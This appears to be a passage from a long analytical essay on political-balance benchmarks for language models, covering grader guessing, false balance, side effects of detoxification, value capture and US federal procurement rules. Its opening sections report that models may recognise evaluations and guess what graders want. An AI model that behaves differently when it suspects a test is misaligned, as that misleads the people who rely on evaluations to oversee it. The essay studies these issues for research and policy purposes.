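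This can happen even if the model doesn't work out that it is being tested. In the newsletter's example, taken from an animal welfare benchmark, a traveler to Thailand asks whether to choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. Writers who compare the two are mostly animal advocates, so a model that continues the text in the usual way will sound like one. Its answer may reveal little about how it would plan a whole trip for someone who never mentioned sanctuaries. Similarly, Törnberg and Schimmel found that models seemed to treat a bare multiple-choice question from a political quiz as coming from a liberal researcher.

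Paired Prompts offers some protection against gaming because the model never sees the matching request. But a request for a short persuasive essay on a standard controversy still looks like a test, and the benchmark's requests are public.

Anthropic has evidence that its models can often tell evaluations from real use. When it released Claude Sonnet 5, the company reported that the model mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished the two. The effect of this awareness on behavior had so far been modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

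The newsletter attempts a more direct check by comparing six models' scores on the animal welfare benchmark with their scores on logic puzzles that require guessing what the puzzle's author had in mind. The scores were modestly correlated, which would be expected if models did well on the welfare benchmark partly by guessing what the grader wanted. A sample of six models is weak evidence, as the post acknowledges, and more capable models might do better on both tests for other reasons.

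None of this evidence shows that a model treats political views fairly in tests and unfairly elsewhere. Researchers could test for this by making the same political request as a bare test prompt and in the middle of an ordinary conversation, then comparing the responses. Records of real use could supply the conversations. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that most people with election questions wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. For judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide how to vote. Researchers could write two versions of such a request that differ only in details hinting at the voter's politics, then check whether a model that scores 99% on matched essays gives equally good advice in response to both.

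## What a balance score leaves out

A developer who relies on a balance score can make a model worse by neglecting qualities the score doesn't cover, such as whether the answers are true. This can happen even if nobody has gamed the score and it accurately shows that the model helps liberals and conservatives equally well, both in tests and in ordinary conversations. Benchmarks can similarly narrow a field's research, but here the narrower focus affects the answers people read.

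### When one side has the evidence

False balance, or both-sidesism, means giving a weakly supported view equal standing with a well-supported one. Phan and colleagues include it among the manipulative techniques their grader checks for, and classify this equal treatment as a bias in favor of the fringe view.

Most political questions involve both facts and values. One example is whether a country should close its coal power plants within ten years.

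| Part of the question | Can evidence settle it? | Fair treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Have people caused most of the warming since 1950? | Yes, and it strongly favors yes | State the finding |
| How much would closing the plants raise electricity bills? | Partly, because forecasts differ | Give the range and explain it |
| How much should people pay now to protect later generations? | No | Present the competing views on equal terms |

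A model would mislead readers about the cause of the warming if it gave both sides equal weight throughout, and it would present somebody's values as fact if it treated the whole question as science.

Truth and equal help are often compatible. If a user asks for an essay against closing the plants, the model can argue that the plan costs too much without denying that people have warmed the climate. They conflict when an essay requires a false claim, such as that people have had no effect on the climate. Anthropic's grader compares arguments partly on their reputable statistics and expert testimony, and an honest model would have few of either for that essay, so the pair would probably fail. To make it pass, a developer would have to train the model to weaken the accurate essay or invent support for the false one.

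Anthropic says it wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to try to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But the grading criteria for arguments make no exception for settled facts. To remove pairs about settled facts from the test, a developer would first have to decide which facts are settled.

A score also can't show why a pair failed. In the 16-language study by Amayuelas and colleagues, climate change was among the topics with the most failures. When the grader found unequal help, the favored side was 11.5 times as likely to be arguing for a position as against it. On climate change, some of that gap could come from better evidence for one side and some from the models' preferences, and an engineer would want to fix only the preferences.

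A benchmark could instead require proportional treatment rather than equal treatment. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) bases its definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, under which articles present significant viewpoints in proportion and avoid exaggerating fringe ones. This standard allows for unequal evidence, but a grader still has to judge which viewpoints are significant, much as Forum AI's experts have to judge what counts as a false equivalence.

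Models don't necessarily drift into false balance when a user expresses doubt. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three small open-weight models about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and analyzed questions of value separately. On climate change, none of the models retreated to false balance. Language asserting the scientific consensus roughly tripled in Llama's answers to strongly skeptical users. On vaccines, however, Llama's rebuttals of myths became weaker. When skepticism about climate change grew over five rounds, Llama also became less firm about basic facts, though firmer in rebutting myths. Cheon tested ordinary released models, so the results don't show what would happen to a model trained to raise a balance score.

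### Do truthful models lean left?

If accurate answers favored one party overall, training for truth would conflict with training for balance. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, looked for this conflict in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, after removing the few political examples they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection, left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

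The results by topic suggest that the models' leftward lean has some cause other than the facts leaning left. A model that had learned to recognize truth should lean most where the evidence is most one-sided, yet the leftward lean on labor unions was more than three times as large as the lean on climate change. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred right-leaning statements, and scientific facts cannot establish whether the death penalty is just. Writing style probably explains the lean for one of the four collections, but Fulay and colleagues could not explain it for the other three.

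Those experiments used models far smaller than today's chatbots and are now mainly of historical interest. Later work has found similar leanings without settling their cause. In *Large Means Left* (2025), Exler, Schutera and colleagues used the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches German voters with parties, and found that larger models aligned more closely with left-leaning parties. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the aims of alignment training, such as avoiding harm, correlate with left-leaning principles. If so, a developer could not remove the lean without changing those aims.

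*The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that the lean need not reach users. The trained model it examined gave neutral answers covering several perspectives to all 84 political prompts, even though measurements of the model's internal activity placed it slightly on the Republican side. None of these later studies repeats the truthfulness experiment on a current chatbot, so the size of any conflict between truth and balance is still unknown.

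The conflict is easiest to see in fact-checking. *@Grok Is This True?* analyzes about 1.67 million requests in which users of the social network X asked Grok or Perplexity, another AI service, to check a claim. Both services rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as human fact-checkers have. A balance test that required equal rates for both parties would count this difference as bias. But if the posts differed in accuracy, a fact-checker could equalize the rates only by rating some posts incorrectly.

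The AI ratings aren't reliable enough to prove that the posts differed as much as their ratings did. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity agreed with them 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time.

### Caveats that the user didn't want

Caveats make a persuasive speech less useful to a student who asked for one. But they raise the model's score for opposing perspectives on Anthropic's test, which counts an answer only if it gets one of the top two grades for hedging. For even-handedness, however, Anthropic instructs the grader to value emotional resonance and rhetorical devices in an argument. A developer who trained a model to raise both scores would reward it both for arguing forcefully and for heavily qualifying the argument.

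Counterarguments are welcome when a model is evaluating evidence, but not when it is writing a persuasive speech. An average over all tasks doesn't show whether a model includes them in the right ones. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are for persuasive speeches and 40 are for analyses. One model includes counterarguments in all 40 analyses and none of the speeches. Another includes them in 40 of the speeches and none of the analyses. Both score 40%, but the second model makes the wrong choice on 80 of the 100 requests.

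The average can also reward unequal treatment, because a model that hedges only one side's essays scores higher for opposing perspectives than one that hedges neither. Amayuelas and colleagues found that answers against a position contained more hedging than answers for it, by 0.43 points on the five-point scale, and that this held in every language.

### Beyond the American left and right

Anthropic's mainly American test gives each topic the same weight. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public, since a model's unfairness about a major election issue affects more people than unfairness about an obscure regulation. Those weights would differ between countries and need frequent updating.

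In a country with many parties, a single left-right score can hide unfairness to particular parties. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how well three models informed users about German and Dutch parties. When the models had good information, they scored between 94% and 99% for each German party. The gaps between parties widened when the information was vague, contradictory or missing. In the worst case, Qwen scored 28 points lower for Die Linke, a left-wing party, than for the others.

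Partiality contributed little to most of these gaps, which came mainly from misreporting the sources or expressing the wrong degree of certainty. Training Qwen to be politically neutral might therefore not help Die Linke's voters at all. The exception was the sanitization measure, on which scores differed most for Die Linke and the far-right AfD. If a model toned down both parties' positions equally, a left-right score would count the errors as balanced, even though both parties' supporters would be worse informed than supporters of parties nearer the center.

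Some disputes don't divide into left and right. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared how models treat different countries in international conflicts. Two Qwen models rejected the premise of a scenario for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of the main test pairs. For the other models, the rate was at most 2.8%. A test built from American party platforms would probably not reveal this uneven treatment.

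A model's balance score can also change when parties change their positions, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model answers ten questions on which two parties disagree, agreeing with the left-wing party on six and the right-wing party on four. The parties then swap positions on tariffs, where the model had agreed with the left. The model's ten answers are the same, but it now agrees with each party on five, so its score moves to the center.

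Developers can separate the two kinds of movement by giving old and new models the same questionnaire. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* did this and found that Grok had moved right on the political compass since an earlier test. But Grok still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew typology quiz, so even a real change may not appear on every scale.

### One balanced answer for everyone

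A balanced answer has room for only a few arguments. If millions of people ask the same chatbot about rent control and receive the same two arguments on each side, they may all miss the same third argument. Newspapers with different slants tend to leave out different things. In the earlier study of Overton coverage, combined answers from eight models represented many more viewpoints than one model did. If developers trained all eight towards the same standard of balance, some of that variety might disappear. This risk is plausible, but the study did not test it.

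A left-right score would not detect such a loss. In the LessWrong discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, participants ask whether a perfectly central score would come from diverse opinions that average out or from consistent centrism. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to hear unusual ideas.

One remedy is to let people choose. Anthropic allows companies that build on Claude to configure it with their own values and perspectives, within its usage policy. A chatbot could likewise give a balanced answer by default and a libertarian or socialist analysis on request. This preserves variety for people who know what to ask for, but not for those who never change the default.

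Models also adapt their answers without an explicit request. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models with a stronger left lean shifted further right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. Steering is easier to defend when users have chosen it and can turn it off.

More variety among chatbots doesn't guarantee that each person encounters more views. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. When both services rated the same post, they agreed only 52.6% of the time, so someone who relied on one would often miss a different assessment from the other.

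### What reducing toxicity also reduced

Researchers have already observed narrowing with toxicity, another contested value. A common definition is rude or disrespectful language likely to drive someone out of a discussion, but people disagree about which remarks qualify. By 2021, researchers were using automatic classifiers to make models less toxic.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, studied four methods on GPT-2, an early language model. To see what else the methods changed, they measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text:

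perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word)

If a model gives each word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. One detoxification method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English, and raised it by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English, and at the strongest setting of another method, it was almost 400 times as high.

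The classifiers had learned from biased examples. People unfamiliar with African-American English had labeled harmless comments as toxic. Many of the truly toxic comments attacked minorities, so the classifiers learned to associate the words for those groups with toxicity.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar harm in a larger model after removing toxic documents from its training data. Human raters confirmed that the output had become less toxic, but the model had also become worse at predicting text about women than text about men, a difference that barely existed before. The score stopped being useful after the strongest interventions, when human raters judged most of the outputs that the classifier still rated as highly toxic to be harmless. With the strictest filtering of training data, about 30% of outputs scoring above 0.5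 for toxicity contained the word "gay".

These results don't describe current chatbots, and Welbl and colleagues thought less biased classifiers might avoid the tradeoff. Researchers have since used the same measure to look for unequal treatment in politics. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) found that, across 420 language pairs, texts from parties with higher perplexity also tended to get worse translations. This held even when a model trained to follow instructions did the translating. The gap existed before that training, so balance training did not create it, but a score based only on political essays would not reveal it.

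A balance classifier could cause the same kind of harm as the toxicity classifiers. If it associated biblical language with partisanship, for example, training against it could make a model worse at helping religious users with nonpolitical requests.

### When the score replaces the value

Narrowing can also change what developers mean by fairness. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes two people who skipped the opera on vacation because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but their trackers scored only steps. Value capture occurs when someone with rich or still-developing values adopts a simplified version from outside without adapting it, and "the simplified version takes over" their decisions, as Nguyen says in a podcast interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value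 Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

Value capture differs from Goodhart's law because people stop consulting the original value, so they may not notice whether the score still measures it. Nguyen illustrates this with American law schools. Some schools used to train activists or serve local minority communities, and applicants had to think about which mission suited them. After a magazine began ranking the schools, most applicants wanted the highest-ranked one they could get into. Many schools abandoned their distinctive missions because pursuing them lowered their rank.

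People can change in this way and still describe their values as they did before, which Nguyen calls application capture. An AI company might still say that it wants to treat people fairly, but judge whether a model is fair enough by whether it scored 99%. By contrast, a developer who regularly checks whether a higher score has produced better answers, and changes the test if it hasn't, is using the score as a tool. Such a developer would release a more accurate model even if its balance score were lower.

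Warnings may not prevent value capture. The United Nations committee behind the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published it with a long report explaining how much it oversimplified. Governments largely ignored the report and competed for higher rankings. Anthropic also warns that other measures of political bias might give quite different results, but news coverage still presented its scores as a contest. This doesn't show that AI companies have undergone value capture, and Nguyen accepts that the clarity of a simple measure sometimes outweighs its drawbacks.

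### Would more measures prevent narrowing?

Developers can reply that nobody has to rely on one score. Anthropic reports tests of bias in question answering and of election integrity in addition to its three measures of political balance. A developer that uses several measures and revises them regularly can correct an omission once someone notices it.

This reply works well for the persuasive speech, because a developer can report caveats separately for speeches and analyses. It also works fairly well for the limits of the American scale, because tests such as *Polistemics* can add parties and countries. Rerunning old models on a revised test can then show whether the models or the parties have moved.

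A separate accuracy score would expose false balance, but someone would have to decide which claims it covers. Fulay and colleagues point out that a factual issue can become politicized, as climate change did, so the list of claims would also need revising.

The toxicity research is a harder case because an added measure can miss the damage it was meant to detect. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit on how much filtering a model's output can raise its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. Under that limit, a filter could discard three-quarters of all texts about women, and nothing else, while raising perplexity on a 100-word text by at most about 1.4%. A developer who checked only perplexity might conclude that the filter was harmless. Counting how often women appeared in the output would reveal the problem, but the developer would have to think of checking that.

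Adding measures also won't prevent value capture if people combine them into one number. The law school ranking already included test scores, grades and graduates' employment, but applicants mostly looked at a school's position. If a developer reports accuracy, helpfulness and balance separately, and a model improves on one but gets worse on another, the developer has to decide which matters more for that model and explain the decision, instead of leaving it to a formula.

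## Who should set the target and keep the score?

A developer can decide for itself how much balance matters until a customer makes balance a condition of sale. The United States government did this in July 2025, and its agencies have since had to work out what counts as balanced and who should check.

The government laboratory that wrote the rules for the 1987 speech tests counted "Bering Strait" as two words, a choice that favored neither competitor. Someone who writes a test of political balance, by contrast, has to decide which topics are political, which views deserve a hearing, and whether an answer may favor one side when the user hasn't asked for an opinion. Each of these decisions makes some models look fairer than others and settles part of the political dispute in someone's favor.

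### The order of July 2025

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

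The order describes three failures. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when asked for pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for people of other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The second case would be a fault under most definitions of balance, because the model treated matching requests differently. But conservatives are the usual critics of all three failures, so an official would learn little from these examples about what a conservative slant looks like.

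Vendors have some freedom in how they comply. The order directs the budget office to avoid prescribing too much, and vendors can be open about a model's ideological judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A vendor that violates the contract gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then cancels, the vendor pays for removing the model.

### What vendors have to show

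The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the memorandum known as M-26-04, sets two levels of evidence. For every language model they buy, agencies must request four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, known as a card
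- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

None of these has to include a measurement of neutrality, although cards often contain benchmark scores. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can ask for system prompts, details of content filters and any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. It can also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. The example in the memorandum is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics".

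Anthropic's Paired Prompts fits that description, but the memorandum names no benchmark, grader or passing score, so an agency may receive scores from different vendors that it cannot compare.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors grade themselves. The budget office's April 2025 general guidance on buying AI requires independent evaluation, but the December memorandum does not mention it. Hickok also criticizes the memorandum for requiring agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most major developers already had federal contracts when it was issued. The memorandum does set a deadline for such changes, before an agency extends a contract, but the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

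### The definition changes from contract to contract

In May 2026 the Department of Energy turned the guidance into a mandatory contract clause with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Contractors must test for political bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and normally repeat the test every year. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at its own expense. A contractor that fails to correct it in time can lose payments, have functions of its system suspended and get a bad mark on the record that agencies consult before awarding new contracts. It's unclear who writes the test, because the clause calls for "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

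The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, took longer. It published a draft clause on March 6, 2026 and a revision on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have let the government test a contractor's system at any time with the government's own benchmarks. The government did not have to disclose them, so a company could have failed a test without seeing the questions.

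The final clause took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause no longer bans partisan judgments and instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. The government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. If it cancels a contract for cause, the vendor is liable for removal costs only up to 25% of the affected order. The day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon gave its buyers template contract language for the two principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) explains that compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording.

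A hypothetical example shows how much the wording matters. A vendor sells a chatbot that sides with unions on labor questions unless a user asks for another view. Every user can read the system prompt that contains this instruction.

| Document | What it requires | Is the chatbot acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favor of dogmas "such as DEI", and no built-in partisan judgments that users can't readily see | Arguably, because users can see the slant |
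| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | The same, but without naming DEI | Arguably, for the same reason |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Names DEI again, and bans built-in partisan judgments even if users can see them | No |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No systematic favor towards any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | No |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity, with possible tests for "unsolicited ideological content" | Unclear |

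So a vendor could comply with the president's order and still violate a contract written to carry it out. The Energy Department's clause also prohibits default answers that disadvantage any viewpoint, but requires answers to be factual. It has no rule for which requirement comes first when the evidence favors one side.

### How companies responded

OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of political balance within four months of the order. The order gave them a commercial reason to do so, but the timing doesn't prove that it caused either test. Anthropic had been assessing its models for political bias since February 2025, five months before Trump signed the order. Anthropic may also have influenced the budget office, which offered prompt pairs as an example a month after Anthropic published Paired Prompts, but again the timing alone doesn't prove it.

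There is better evidence that companies influenced GSA's contract terms. By August, the June draft had drawn more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' coalition whose members often supply models that other companies built. The coalition argued that such contractors cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia was more concerned about publishers of open models, who might have to meet obligations to a government they had never dealt with.

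Most of the neutrality language was gone two months later. A GSA spokesperson said that the revised clause "reflects that engagement", but did not say which comments led to which changes. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman attributes the changes to "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

The first prominent complaint under the order concerned xAI's Grok. A coalition that included Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned the budget office that buying Grok violated the order. The coalition cited Grok's conspiratorial claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust deniers' talking points. Hickok writes that as of March 2026, the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people.

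Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test in November 2025. The test uses matched requests about American policy, which don't show whether a model repeats conspiracy theories, so an agency that relied on that score would have had little reason to reject Grok 4.

### Four possible scorekeepers

The table compares a developer, a government body, an independent research group and a panel drawn from opposing sides, with a real example of each.

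| Scorekeeper | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Political pressure | Ability to keep items secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic's Paired Prompts) | Knows its models best | Severe, because it ranks its own products | Moderate, because governments are customers | Can hide items from rivals but not from itself |
| Government body (GSA's automated tests) | Knows its own uses of AI, but may have to hire testers | No product to sell, but an interest in how models describe its policies | Severe | Good, because contracts can restrict use of the items |
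| Research group (the slant survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall) | Good at measurement, with little access to how developers train models | Usually small, but depends on outside jobs and funding | Depends on who pays | Fair, though developers' servers receive the prompts |
| Panel from opposing sides (the participants in PARETO) | Knows what each side finds fair, but not necessarily the facts | Members have opposing interests | Hard to influence both sides at once | Poor, because thousands of people read the answers |

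Developers would find it hardest to persuade the public that their scores are impartial, even if they rank competitors above themselves, as Anthropic did. Their tests are still valuable for daily engineering, because developers can run them on unfinished models that nobody else has.

Unlike the laboratory that ran the speech tests, a government that scored chatbots for political balance would have a stake in their answers, such as those about its own immigration policy. This conflict of interest would exist under any president, and it is greatest where the officials who choose the test questions report directly to the president.

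A university group with secure funding avoids both problems, though its researchers' independence can change during their careers. Hall, one of the three academics behind the slant survey, also works at Forum AI, a company that built its own neutrality test. That doesn't discredit the survey, but a permanent scorekeeper would need rules on outside work and would have to disclose its funding.

A panel has the best claim to speak for people who disagree. In PARETO, though, the researchers chose the issues, the prompts and the questions that sorted people into sides. If a panel is to control the target, its members need a say over those choices too. They would also need expert help to spot false statements that both sides like.

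Dividing the work would make sense. Researchers could draft the items, members of each side could reject unfair ones and rate the answers, and an organization with no model to sell could run the test. A government could then require the results without writing the questions.

### Open tests and secret ones

Because Anthropic's test is public, outsiders can look for flaws in it, but any developer can also train on the prompts. Secret prompts are harder to train on, but if a secret test counted nuance as left-wing, as PoliticsBench did, only its owner could notice.

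Secrecy does more damage in a test of balance than in a mathematics test. Few people would worry about hidden equations as long as the answers were correct. But in a test of balance, the wording of the questions or the instructions to the grader can favor one side, so critics need to see both.

It is also hard to keep a test secret after using it. Testing a model that runs on its developer's computers requires sending the prompts there, and the developer could store them. A government can restrict this by contract. GSA's March draft classified its benchmarks as government data and prohibited contractors from training on such data. A university that pays for ordinary access to a model has less bargaining power.

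A scorekeeper could publish its definitions, grader instructions and sample items in advance, keep the test items secret until it has scored every model, and then release them for critics to examine. It would need new items each year, including some with unfamiliar topics and formats, because developers would still learn what kind of question to expect. It would also have to run older models on the new items for comparison.

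### Error bars and appeals

A score used to award or cancel contracts needs more protection than one that guides an engineer. Suppose an agency requires a model to pass at least 95% of 400 fresh prompt pairs, and a model's true pass rate is 96%. If the pairs are independent, the model will fall short about one time in eight through bad luck. If the agency tests it every month with new pairs, the chance of at least one failure in a year is:

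1 − (7/8)^12 ≈ 0.80

The model would probably fail at some point despite meeting the standard all year. If the agency acted only after the model also failed a second test on another fresh set, the chance of a wrongful penalty would be 1 in 64 each month, or about 17% over the year. A larger test would reduce that chance further. Published error bars would show vendors and the public when a result is too close to call.

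Error bars based on the number of pairs don't cover differences between graders, so the scorekeeper should use several graders from different companies and report each one's result. People from opposing sides should check a sample of the verdicts, and the scorekeeper should report how often each side agrees with them.

Definitions will need revision too, and the way GSA revised its AI contract clause offers a partial model. The agency published drafts, took two rounds of comments and changed the text. It then issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations, with formal rulemaking still to come, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A scorekeeper could revise its definitions the same way and number each version, so that nobody compares scores based on different versions.

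Finally, a vendor needs a way to dispute a bad result. The Energy Department's clause gives the vendor written notice and time to make corrections, but does not require the department to show the vendor the failed answers or let an outsider review the verdict. General contract law may offer a remedy, though a vendor would struggle to argue that a test was unfair without seeing it. The scorekeeper could show the failed items to the vendor and an independent reviewer, then retire those items from the test.

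### Protecting users or controlling speech

Someone who consults a government chatbot sees one answer and usually can't switch to a competitor. The government, as a large customer, can demand system prompts and test results that researchers rarely get. Even critics of the federal rules see value in government scrutiny of models. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will she wants the government to evaluate models for bias. Hickok thinks the government should go further by requiring independent evaluations and making problems public.

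McSherry objects to tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that "could mean very different things to different people". In August 2026 her organization joined the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two others in asking GSA to remove the neutrality requirement. According to EPIC (2026), officials who apply undefined terms with their own benchmarks have great discretion over which models comply. They could use that discretion to push developers towards the politics of whoever is in office.

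The order applies only to what the government buys, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market. But at the signing, Trump encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). A developer could satisfy federal buyers with a separate system prompt and leave its public chatbot unchanged. If the tests measured behavior that a prompt couldn't change, retraining the model for everyone might be cheaper.

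The official definition can also change after an election. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with President Biden's, which treated discrimination by AI as a danger. Trump described that concern with equity as "toxic". A later administration could use the same contract powers to reverse the definition again.

GSA's final clause reduces this risk but does not remove it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another of the four groups, told Will that the shorter text leaves less opportunity for political misuse, but that an official could still "attempt to force the hand of a vendor". The power to suspend a model at any time matters even if nobody uses it, because a cautious vendor may change its model in advance.

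Much of this disagreement depends on how much an official can decide after seeing a model's answers. A rule that a model must contain no "ideological content" leaves officials a great deal of discretion. They would have little if vendors instead had to publish their results on several named, independently run tests, and those results would also inform users. But disclosure rules also have to be specific. The December guidance does not specify how detailed a model card must be, and Hickok found that the card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".
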